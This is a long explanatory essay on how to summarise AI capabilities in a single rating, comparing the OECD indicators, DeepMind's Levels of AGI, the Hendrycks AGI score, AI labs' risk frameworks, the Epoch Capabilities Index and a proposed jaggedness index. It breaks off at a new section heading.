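The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026, to cover reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. In the summer of 2026 it still described the indicators as a beta version, with AI between levels 2 and 3. The project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no revised ratings, so the existing ones appear to be two years old. The OECD had nevertheless used the indicators by then to build *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which estimates how close AI is to meeting the requirements of different occupations.

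In July 2025, weeks after the OECD published a rating of 2 out of 5 for AI problem solving, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. The two results are compatible. At level 2, a system solves problems "described using conventional domain abstractions", which in mathematics means numbers, triangles and functions. At level 3, the problem is stated in everyday language, and the system has to work out the abstractions for itself. Level 4 adds everyday common sense. Olympiad problems are extremely hard, but they are stated in mathematical terms, so solving all six would not by itself raise a system to level 3. The question about the car and the repair shop is trivial for a driver, but it belongs at level 3 or 4.

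The OECD's scale distinguishes quite well between what is easy and what is hard for AI. But an official who sees "Problem solving: 2 out of 5" will probably think AI is bad at difficult problems, and would not guess that level 2 includes Olympiad mathematics. The experts separately ranked language models below symbolic AI because they were brittle and prone to making things up. The Olympiad result does undermine that judgement, because the systems that won gold were language models writing proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

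### Google DeepMind's levels and the word "most"

The OECD complains that some other scales describe human abilities in terms too abstract to measure. It cites *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. The scale's two dimensions are performance, which runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5, and generality, which is either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance compared with people |
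|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The scheme rates AlphaGo, a Google program that beat the world's best Go players, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the leading chatbots of 2024 were rated only "Emerging AGI" because their abilities were broad but inconsistent. The scheme grades autonomy separately, so a system doesn't gain a level just because its owner lets it act without supervision.

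To get a general rating, a system has to reach the required performance across a range of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, describes this as a minimum performance threshold across tasks, which suggests a floor, where the weakest task sets the level. Other accounts, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, require the performance on "most tasks". These two rules can give an uneven system very different ratings. If the five ratings of Systems A and B were levels of performance in this scheme, a strict floor would make A Emerging and B an Expert. If "most tasks" meant three of the five domains, A would be a Virtuoso and B would still be an Expert.

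The original scheme refers to "most" tasks but doesn't specify which tasks or what proportion of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several ways of defining AGI, finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified more fully and that nobody has set a procedure for revising the levels. Two honest assessors could therefore give the same system ratings two levels apart.

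A level that sets a minimum for most tasks doesn't show how far a system exceeds that minimum on some tasks or falls short of it on others. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as the Competent level and expects the first system to qualify to be superhuman on many tasks already, so a reader who takes "median human level" to mean something like an average office worker will be misled. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) objects to AGI thresholds for a related reason. A system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. The Google DeepMind scheme leaves out physical tasks, but poor planning or memory could also keep a dangerous system from counting as AGI under that scheme.

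Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's main criticism is that "narrow" and "general" are the only choices. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered and how diverse those kinds are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a category between narrow and general for systems that are expert in some specialism and weaker elsewhere. Its examples are MedPrompt and Med-Gemini, which adapt general language models to medicine. Both proposals accommodate jagged systems better, but a hospital could not learn from either label which tasks such a system gets wrong.

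### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, a paper led by Dan Hendrycks of the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, averages a model's scores across ten cognitive domains, each worth 10% of the total. A total of 100% means matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

| Domain (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
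|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total shows a real and rapid improvement between the two models. The lowest domain score would not have shown it, because both models score 0 on storing new long-term memories. The highest domain score would have risen from 8 to 10, the top of the scale. The highest score that at least six of the ten domains match or exceed doubles from 2 to 4.

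The total doesn't show where the 30 extra points came from. Ten came from vision and hearing, where the earlier model scored nothing, and thirteen came from mathematics and reasoning. Retrieval and speed contributed none. Someone who wanted a model to work only with text would care about the gains in mathematics and reasoning but could ignore those in vision and hearing.

Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that the total could mislead. In their example, a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on storing new memories would have a kind of amnesia. A system that scored nine out of ten in every domain would also total 90%, but it would be very different to work with. They recommend publishing the profile with the total, and concede that equal weights are only one of many reasonable choices.

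They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit its power. That analogy fits the minimum much better than an average. If memory storage limited everything else, GPT-5 would have been no more capable than GPT-4, which is plainly false. People got a lot of work out of GPT-5 by giving it the documents it needed each time. Some weaknesses cripple a system for certain jobs and hardly matter for others, and no fixed rule can capture that.

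A geometric mean is a compromise. It multiplies the scores together and, for five domains, takes the fifth root, so a very low score does more damage than in an ordinary average. System A gets 2.9 on this measure and System B gets 3.4. A single zero still brings the whole result to zero, however, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would tie again. (Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids fixed weights by fitting a statistical model to many benchmarks.)

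### Rungs reached out of order

Another approach is to describe a sequence of achievements and report how far AI has climbed. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a ladder with five stages:

1. chatbots, which can hold a conversation;
2. reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools to hand;
3. agents, which can spend several days acting on a user's behalf;
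4. innovators, which help to invent things;
5. organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

The company placed itself on the first rung, close to the second, and regarded the ladder as a work in progress.

A scale like this gives a clear answer only if every system that reaches a level has also reached all the levels below it. Psychologists call a test with this property a Guttman scale. School arithmetic comes fairly close, since a child who can do long division can almost certainly subtract.

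AI hasn't progressed through the levels in order. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most day-long research tasks without help, and the third level requires them to work for several days. Yet they were already contributing to AI research, which surely counts as some help with invention, part of the fourth level. Mollick's teams of agents had begun to behave like an organisation, with a rule book and outside consultants. Some models still told people to walk to the car wash, an unexpected mistake for a system at the second level.

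The level depends on how the assessor treats a stage whose requirements the system only partly meets. Suppose a system can do 95% of what the second stage requires, 40% of the third and 30% of the fourth. An assessor who demands 90% of each stage before moving to the next will place it at stage two, while one who looks for the highest stage with any real success will place it at stage four. A company seeking investment has an obvious reason to prefer the method that gives the higher level, while a company hoping to avoid regulation may prefer the other.

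The scale is still easy to remember and gives people some idea of what might come next, but it works better as a list of things to watch for than as a measurement.

### When the highest rating wins

Safety policies have often used a model's highest rating in any category as its overall rating, because weakness in cyberattacks does not offset a dangerous capability with pathogens. OpenAI adopted this rule in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy on severe risks. The framework had four risk categories, each rated low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its overall rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

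In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion, so its overall rating was medium. The evidence for the persuasion rating was thin. In a test with political topics, the model's material was no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, though it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases. Averaging the four ratings, taking the lowest or taking the most common would each have given GPT-4o a low overall rating.

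The weakness of using the maximum rating became apparent over the next six months, when OpenAI published ratings for two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, and for deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports.

| System | Persuasion | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Autonomy | Cybersecurity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
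| o1 (September 2024) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Deep research (February 2025) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Three categories rose from low to medium, one after another, while the overall rating stayed the same. A journalist or minister who followed only the overall rating would have seen no change. But OpenAI published the category ratings too, so nobody had to rely on the overall one. The rule also served its main purpose, because a high rating in any category would have blocked the release.

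In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this framework with one that has no overall rating. It dropped the low and medium levels, removed persuasion from the tracked categories, and set separate thresholds for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, worked in a similar way. They were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model would reach level 3 (ASL-3) if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Either danger was enough, so the overall level was the maximum across the two.

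After a revision in October 2024, the levels referred mainly to sets of safeguards, which a model needed once it crossed one of several capability thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The label came from that one domain, and Anthropic's limits on users were aimed narrowly at it too, but people spoke of "an ASL-3 model" as though the label described the model's abilities in general. The single level was enough to show that the model needed stronger safeguards, but the choice of safeguards depended on its capability profile.

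Since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, the policy has centred on safety roadmaps and published Risk Reports, which discuss a model's dangers at length instead of relying on a number.

### What each rule hides

Someone who sees only the final level can still infer something about the profile, but the rules differ in how much they leave open.

An average of 3.4 over five domains guarantees very little about the score in any one of them. Systems A and B both have this average, and so would a system with three 5s and two 1s. Averaging mainly hides weaknesses, because high scores in other domains offset them.

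A minimum of 3 guarantees that no domain is below 3, which is useful to anyone who needs a system to be dependable in every domain. But it hides every strength, so System B could improve to 5 in planning and memory without changing its level, even if one of those improvements made it dangerous.

If the level is the highest of the five domain scores, a level of 5 means that at least one domain is at the top of the scale. It doesn't show which one, and the other four could have any score. Once one domain reaches 5, the others can all improve without changing the level.

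If a system is rated 4 under a "most" rule, its ratings in a minority of the domains could be anything. For System A, those domains are planning and memory, which a buyer would rely on in an assistant that manages a long project. And if the assessors rated the best machine in each domain, as the OECD did, even a complete list of ratings doesn't show whether any one system can do everything on it.

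## If most test scores rise together, is one number enough?

One number is enough to rank AI models roughly and track how fast they improve, but it doesn't show whether a model's abilities are even, because the statistics behind it only compare models with each other.

The statistical case for a single number is stronger than the rating scales above might suggest. Each of those scales depends on an aggregation rule that somebody chose. A statistician can instead calculate from the scores how much detail a single number would lose, which for AI benchmarks is surprisingly little.

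### Good at one test, good at the next

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models and ignores how far apart their scores are.

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation for every pair in a set of 15 or 17 benchmarks (it gives both numbers) and found a median of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

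If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 between coding and mathematics means that a model that beats another at coding will also beat it at mathematics about three times in four. For two different coding tests, the correlation is 0.79, so the model that wins on one will win on the other about four times in five. On these figures, a coding test predicts a model's mathematics score nearly as well as it predicts the model's score on another coding test.

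### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the difference in people's scores across many tests.

Principal component analysis is a common way to look for a single number that summarises the scores. It treats each model as a point on a graph with one axis per benchmark. If the scores rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first component is the line along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first in which the models differ most. If the cloud is thin enough, a model's position on the first component is enough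 to estimate its benchmark scores closely.

Analysts report how much of the total variance (the spread in all the scores) the first component accounts for. This share is closely related to the average correlation between the tests. If four benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share is (1 + 3r)/4, which is 92.5% when r is 0.9. The share is still 25% when r is zero, so the minimum is fairly high in a study with only four or five tests.

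Several teams have run this analysis, or the closely related factor analysis, on AI models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used hundreds of mostly small models from the Hugging Face website. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) took its scores from Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) followed major models from 2019 to 2025. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) covered only models from the GPT-3 era. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, used Epoch's own data.

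| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor with 66% of the variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 (of 39 collected) | 5 (of 14) | One component with 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | One component with about half, and a small second one |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors with 82% between them |

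In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, compared with the 66% Ilić and Gignac found in AI models. A single factor therefore seems to explain more of the differences between AI models than between people. Ilić and Gignac warn that their choice of tests may have inflated the 66%, since none of the twelve involved spatial ability. But narrow testing probably isn't the whole explanation. Their tests had an average correlation of 0.73, while even the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test only reach 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

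Burnell and colleagues are the exception. They found three factors, which were comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). This is weak evidence, because their data covered barely more models than tasks and the three-factor solution fitted poorly. It scored 0.70 on a measure of fit where Ilić and Gignac look for at least 0.95. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. If that training causes both effects, it could raise or lower a model's overall score, depending on how many tests of each kind the score includes.

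### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Principal component analysis needs a score for every model on every test. In practice many scores are missing, so Burnham had to fill the gaps with estimates based on similar cases. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this step. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's method and applies it to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the number a complete table would hold.

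The method gives each model one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−x), that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how sharply scores rise around that point, and it is steep when the tasks in a benchmark are all about equally hard.

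For example, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score 23% and GPT-5 should score 88%. With a slope of 1, the scores would be 40% and 66%. The second benchmark would separate these two models less clearly but be useful for a wider range of models.

A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, so nobody has to decide in advance which benchmarks are hard. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their tests. This makes it possible to follow progress over many years, even though a typical benchmark is too hard for every model when it appears and too easy a year or two later.

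The scale has no natural zero or unit, so in the published index Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It rates a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and says that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

### How well does it predict?

The formula accounts for most of the differences in score between models. The usual measure of this is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every model the average score. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures slightly overstate how well the formula predicts scores, because it was fitted to the same scores.

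METR's time horizons offer a stricter test. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to estimate how capability relates to time horizon, then checked the relationship on the rest, where R² was 0.85. The science benchmark GPQA alone gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for single benchmarks was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, so that figure could easily be luck.

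The index can also reveal changes that a single benchmark would miss. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and about 0.69 a year afterwards. METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration in 2024, which makes the finding more believable. On its own it would be weak evidence, because the same method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that contained none.

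This is a strong case for a single number. Someone who knows only a model's place on the index can make a decent guess at its score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on, and can usually tell this year's models from last year's. Choosing between the current leaders is harder. In the 2025 data, the top ten models were all within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. Each model's particular strengths can easily outweigh differences that small.

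Ho and colleagues explain why a single number cannot fully describe what AI can do. One model may be better at coding while another is better with images, and no single ranking can show both. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

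Burnham's second component shows the same split. Models score higher on it for doing well at operating a computer and other tasks that an agent does step by step, and lower for doing well at understanding video and advanced mathematics. He couldn't find a good name for it until a colleague looked at the list and said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. "Claudiness" is only just statistically distinguishable from noise, but it fits what people already knew about Anthropic's priorities.

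### A perfect correlation and a growing gap

None of this shows that a model's abilities are even. Suppose three models take a mathematics test and a test of everyday chores.

| | Mathematics | Chores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 15 | 65 |

Every 30 extra points in mathematics come with 5 extra points in chores, so the correlation is exactly 1. The first component accounts for 100% of the variance, which is the strongest general factor possible. But the best model is also the most uneven, and the gap between its two scores is more than four times as large as the weakest model's. If people score 50 in mathematics and 90 in chores, Model 3 is 30 points ahead of them in mathematics and 75 points behind in chores.

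The analysis misses the gap because correlation ignores the average level of each test. Analysts also usually rescale every benchmark to the same average and spread before they look for components. After that, 15% in chores and 80% in mathematics each count only as the best result in the group.

Epoch's formula keeps the raw scores but explains the gap differently. If the mathematics test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the three models have capabilities of about −1.4, 0 and 1.4. Giving the chores test a difficulty of 5.2 and a gentler slope of 0.44 reproduces all six scores to within one percentage point. The formula therefore attributes the models' weakness at chores to the chores test being extremely hard. People can do chores without thinking, but the formula doesn't reflect this because no people took the tests.

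A general factor describes differences between models. It would show up just as clearly if every model were superhuman at mathematics and very poor at chores, provided that the models that were better at mathematics were also slightly better at chores.

Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, as the three invented models show, if "underlying abilities" means what factor analysis measures. The ADeLe Team, whose own method rates models on 18 separate abilities, argue that these two beliefs are inconsistent. But they are right about a more serious weakness of factor analysis. It can't detect an ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, because such an ability creates no differences between models. If all three models had scored 5% on chores, the chores test would have dropped out of the analysis, although its result would have been the most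 important thing to tell someone who wanted help around the house.

Haznitrama and colleagues found both a general factor and a pattern of results very unlike that of humans. They gave models Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve completing a grid of patterns, as pictures and as text. The models did better with text. People got 81% of the picture puzzles right in earlier research, but a pilot group of nine people got only about 44% of the text ones right. Those two groups of people were small and different, but models also did worse with images on two other tests in the paper. On one of those tests, eleven people did about equally well in both formats.

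### Older models are worse at everything

A second objection is that the general factor may mostly reflect the passage of time. Suppose someone tests children aged 6 to 16 in spelling and the long jump. The scores will correlate strongly, because older children are better at both. Among ten-year-olds alone, most of the correlation will probably disappear, so the correlation across all ages is poor evidence that spelling and jumping depend on one ability.

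AI models have a similar problem. Epoch AI points out that some benchmarks have results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank these two in the same order.

To try to remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains only part of the general factor. Models that score well for their date in one area tend to do so in others.

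He also looked at models released close together, using four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The "fall" in his title refers to this decline: a single dimension accounted for less of the difference between models, even though scores kept rising throughout. Krakauer's explanation is that companies once followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, then began to specialise, for instance in models that reason at length before they answer.

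The explanation is plausible, but the last row of the table is weak evidence because it covers only four models on four tests, too few for the usual significance check. No second factor passed that check in any period where he could run it. The drop from 92% to 80% compares a group of eight models with a group of seven.

Krakauer also sees signs of trade-offs. Once he removes the general factor from his five main benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the general factor makes each model's remaining scores roughly cancel out, so a model that is above expectations on one test has to be below on another. With five tests of equal weight and equal remaining spread, the average correlation would be −0.25 even without any trade-offs. Which tests remain positively correlated, such as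 competition mathematics and graduate-level science, is more informative than the fact that most correlations are negative.

### Is it an ability or just size?

Even if the general factor isn't an effect of time, it may not be an ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark results is largely a stand-in for model size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and the general factor, which is substantial but leaves much of the variation to other causes, such as better data and training.

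The reason scores rise together matters a lot to an official who sees the index go up by ten points and wonders whether the models have also improved at something nobody tested. It hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict benchmark scores.

Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it raises performance on every task. In the "contingent" one, models have many unrelated abilities, and scores rise together because companies pay to improve all of them at once. Benchmark results would look much the same in either world. But in the contingent world, a skill that no customer pays for and no benchmark covers could fail to improve even as the index rises.

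He leans slightly towards the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to do if every skill improved without it. He acknowledges that neither argument is decisive. The answer may well be in between, with similar skills improving together and dissimilar ones not.

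A good test would be an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained their models for. If scores on it still followed the index, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual.

### The choice of tests

Another objection is that the general factor may be strong because benchmark designers keep testing similar things. Ho and colleagues concede that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Although a formula sets the difficulties and slopes, people still choose the tests, and a field with many benchmarks has more influence than a field with few.

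Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity deal with part of this problem. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model rated 160 but is weaker on other tests. The cyber index uses many benchmarks that the general index leaves out. Someone worried about cyberattacks should therefore look at the cyber index first, because the general index reflects only some of the available evidence about hacking. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

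The correlations remain high even between categories as different as coding and mathematics, but both involve tasks with answers that a computer can check, and companies train hard for both. Correlations may be weaker on tasks unlike these. In a study by Haznitrama and colleagues, scores on picture puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, although the study's whole set of tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the same average. Only ten models took part, so the 0.09 could be far off, and one odd result among several tests isn't surprising.

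Tests that people find easy and AI finds hard are particularly scarce. Designers want benchmarks that stay difficult for a while, so they naturally look to graduate-level science rather than everyday tasks such as cooking. When such a test does exist, its scores can still fit the general factor closely, as the scores on the chores did.

### Adding people to the index

The most direct way to test a single scale is to put people on it. In late summer 2026, a four-axis version of Epoch's index included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models.

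A single number works poorly when people are placed on the same scale as models. Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. Epoch's formula predicts that whoever has the higher capability will score higher on every benchmark, so it cannot put people ahead on puzzles and models ahead in science. To make a workable single scale that included people, the builders had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

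The four-axis version gives every test-taker four abilities, and each benchmark draws on them in different proportions. A strong ability can make up for a weak one, as in an average. This version predicted scores that the builders had held back much better than a single scale did. The data included people and tests that people find easy, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that one number works well for models alone.

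The builders named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

| Axis | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence") | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every group, including committees of experts |
| Long tasks for agents | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | Unclear, because no current model has taken them |

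The models' lead in science may overstate their ability as scientists. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry, the best model scored 81% and specialists with doctorates scored 43%. But every model on this axis since 2023 has outscored the people it was compared with, and nobody thinks the 2023 models were better scientists than a committee of experts. The tests seem to reward recalling facts from across a field, which is useful but only a small part of doing science.

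The exact positions are uncertain too. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, or about six per test-taker, and with so little data, repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes. To get a stable result, the builders had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently, although the best models were still below average adults on the puzzles in those runs.

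For these reasons, it isn't safe to conclude that AI has exactly four abilities, or to rely on the dates when lines on the charts cross. The argument against a single scale is much firmer because it doesn't depend on the added assumptions. It follows from the raw scores, which show people doing better than a model on one test and worse than the same model on another.

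## Can unevenness be measured, and is it shrinking?

Measuring how uneven a model's abilities are requires test scores on a common scale. Tracking that unevenness over time also requires tests that stay informative as models improve. Researchers have a reasonable formula for measuring unevenness but lack the data to track it, although several well-known weaknesses have disappeared quickly.

### The jaggedness index

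Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of a model's human-normalised scores across the tasks chosen for its profile. To normalise a score, the evaluator subtracts the average human score on that task and divides by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely people differ. This gives a z-score, where 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the human average, or better than about 84% of people if their scores follow a bell curve.

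Some z-scores are enormous, since a model can know far more facts than any person. The evaluator therefore clips them at a limit C, so that one extreme result can't swamp the rest:

z = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / s))

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and s is the human standard deviation. Morris and colleagues use 3 as an example of the limit, which only about one person in a thousand would exceed. The index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores:

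J = √(Σ(z − z̄)² / N)

where z̄ is the average of the z-scores and N is the number of tasks. J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task. It can't exceed C, which it reaches only when half the tasks are at the upper limit and half at the lower.

The paper's worked example uses the AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Human entrants average 6.24 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5. People average 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The last row of the table adds an imaginary model with full marks on both.

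| Model | AIME | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 | z-score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scorer | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AIME z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. Its two z-scores average 0.49 and each lies 1.50 from that average, so J is 1.50. With only two tasks, J is always half the gap between the z-scores. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests but much more on the puzzles, so J fell to 0.91. Morris and colleagues interpret the fall as Gemini becoming smoother, though they present the example as an illustration of the method and leave real estimates to later research.

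That caution is justified, because small changes to the example alter the result a lot. The AIME baseline comes from students who qualified through an earlier contest, while the puzzle baseline comes from the general public. If the general public took the AIME, most people would presumably solve almost nothing, and both Gemini models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. Their indices would then be about 2.0 and 1.3.

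The perfect scorer is a more serious problem. Its index of 0.47 reflects only the tests' ceilings, which sit at different heights above the human average. Such a model might be very bad at planning or memory and still get 0.47. As models approach full marks on both tests, their indices must also approach 0.47, so saturated tests alone can make models look smoother. A model with full marks on the puzzles would score as perfectly smooth if it averaged 11.7 on the AIME, and as more jagged if it then learned to solve the remaining problems.

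Adding a single task can even reverse the trend. If the profile included a memory task on which both Gemini models were at −3, the index would be 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, making the newer model more jagged. Memory that weak is plausible, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in *A Definition of AGI*.

Clipping can also hide a growing gap. Once a model reaches the limit in one domain, further improvement there doesn't affect J. If its weaker domains then improve slightly, J falls, even if the actual gap between its strongest and weakest domains has grown.

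### Is a gap in mathematics the same size as a gap in puzzles?

More tasks and better human data would fix some of these problems, but the tasks would still lack a common unit. In the example, 3.5 contest problems count the same in J as 22.8 percentage points on visual puzzles, because each is one human standard deviation. It is hard to say what would make that equivalence right or wrong.

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that test scores usually rank models in the right order but give little information about the distances between them. Someone who gets six out of ten mathematics questions right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. The value of an extra point also depends on the task. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time may be as useless as one that is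 right 90% of the time, whereas a system that makes a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts could already be transformative.

Dividing by the human standard deviation puts the scores into the same units, but the spread of human scores may have little to do with how much a shortfall matters. IQ has the same problem. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal because psychologists defined the scale that way, not because anyone has shown that they are equal differences in intelligence.

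For example, suppose people average 98% at reading clocks, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 50% at algebra, with a standard deviation of 25. A model that reads 92% of clocks correctly has a z-score of −3, while one that can't do any algebra has a z-score of −2. The index therefore counts misreading 8% of clocks as the larger deficit. That is defensible if the aim is to find failures that would be strange in a person, since hardly anyone misreads that many clocks, but it is a poor guide to which failure will do more harm.

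Readers can easily make the same mistake with charts that put human and AI scores side by side. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) includes one covering medical diagnosis, science questions, office tasks and household robots, and warns readers to compare people with AI within each row but never one row with another.

Some claims about unevenness hold regardless of how the scale is spaced. Whether a model scores above or below the median person depends only on the order of the scores, so "ahead of the median person in mathematics and behind in puzzles" is a much safer statement than "40% less jagged than last year". A count of the tasks on which a model falls below the median person is cruder than J, but it doesn't require a common unit.

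### Seven years of puzzles

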